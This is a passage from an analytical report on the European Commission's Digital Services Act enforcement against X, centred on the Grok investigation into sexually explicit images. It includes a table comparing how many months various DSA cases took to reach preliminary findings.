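In January 2025, members of the European Parliament were already calling for faster action against X, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU tech chief defends Commission's digital enforcement in face of criticism*. A year later, ten days before the Grok investigation opened, Ireland's Labour Party (2026) argued in a letter that the harm already justified decisive enforcement. Greens/EFA, a group in the Parliament, cited a report in the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the Commission had earlier halted the investigation because of American tariff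 threats.

The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, contains no preliminary findings, interim measures or decision on Grok. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described the outcome as open.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmark, advertising, data access | December 2023 | July 2024 | 7 |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | 9 |
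| Pornhub | May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | 15 |
| Meta: scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | 31 |
| X: DSA.100100 | December 2023 | None | 35 so far |
| X: Grok | January 2026 | None | 10 so far |

Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, defended the Commission's enforcement as "swift and decisive" and listed its proceedings, requests and retention orders. The list shows that the Commission has been active but does not explain the long gaps between steps. A better reason for moving cautiously is that X is challenging the last decision in court, partly over access to the file, and a procedural mistake could make the Commission lose a case. The Grok investigation also depends on an untested reading of "related systems".

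These reasons do not fully explain the delay in DSA.100100. Judging whether a platform's safeguards work takes more evidence than checking an advertising archive, and the case against Meta took almost as long. But the cases against Temu and Pornhub also concerned risk assessments, and the Commission reached preliminary findings in both within ten months.

The Commission opened its investigation of Grok soon after the images appeared, but more than six months after Poland's request. It said then that it might impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments to its service. It had made a similar threat in April 2024, when it announced that it intended to impose interim measures on TikTok over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later.

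According to Rankin (2026), in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images made by Grok*, X had already restricted Grok when the case opened, but an official said the changes had not convinced the Commission. The restrictions made interim measures harder to justify. The reports of June and September strengthened the argument for them, but the Commission has not announced any since.
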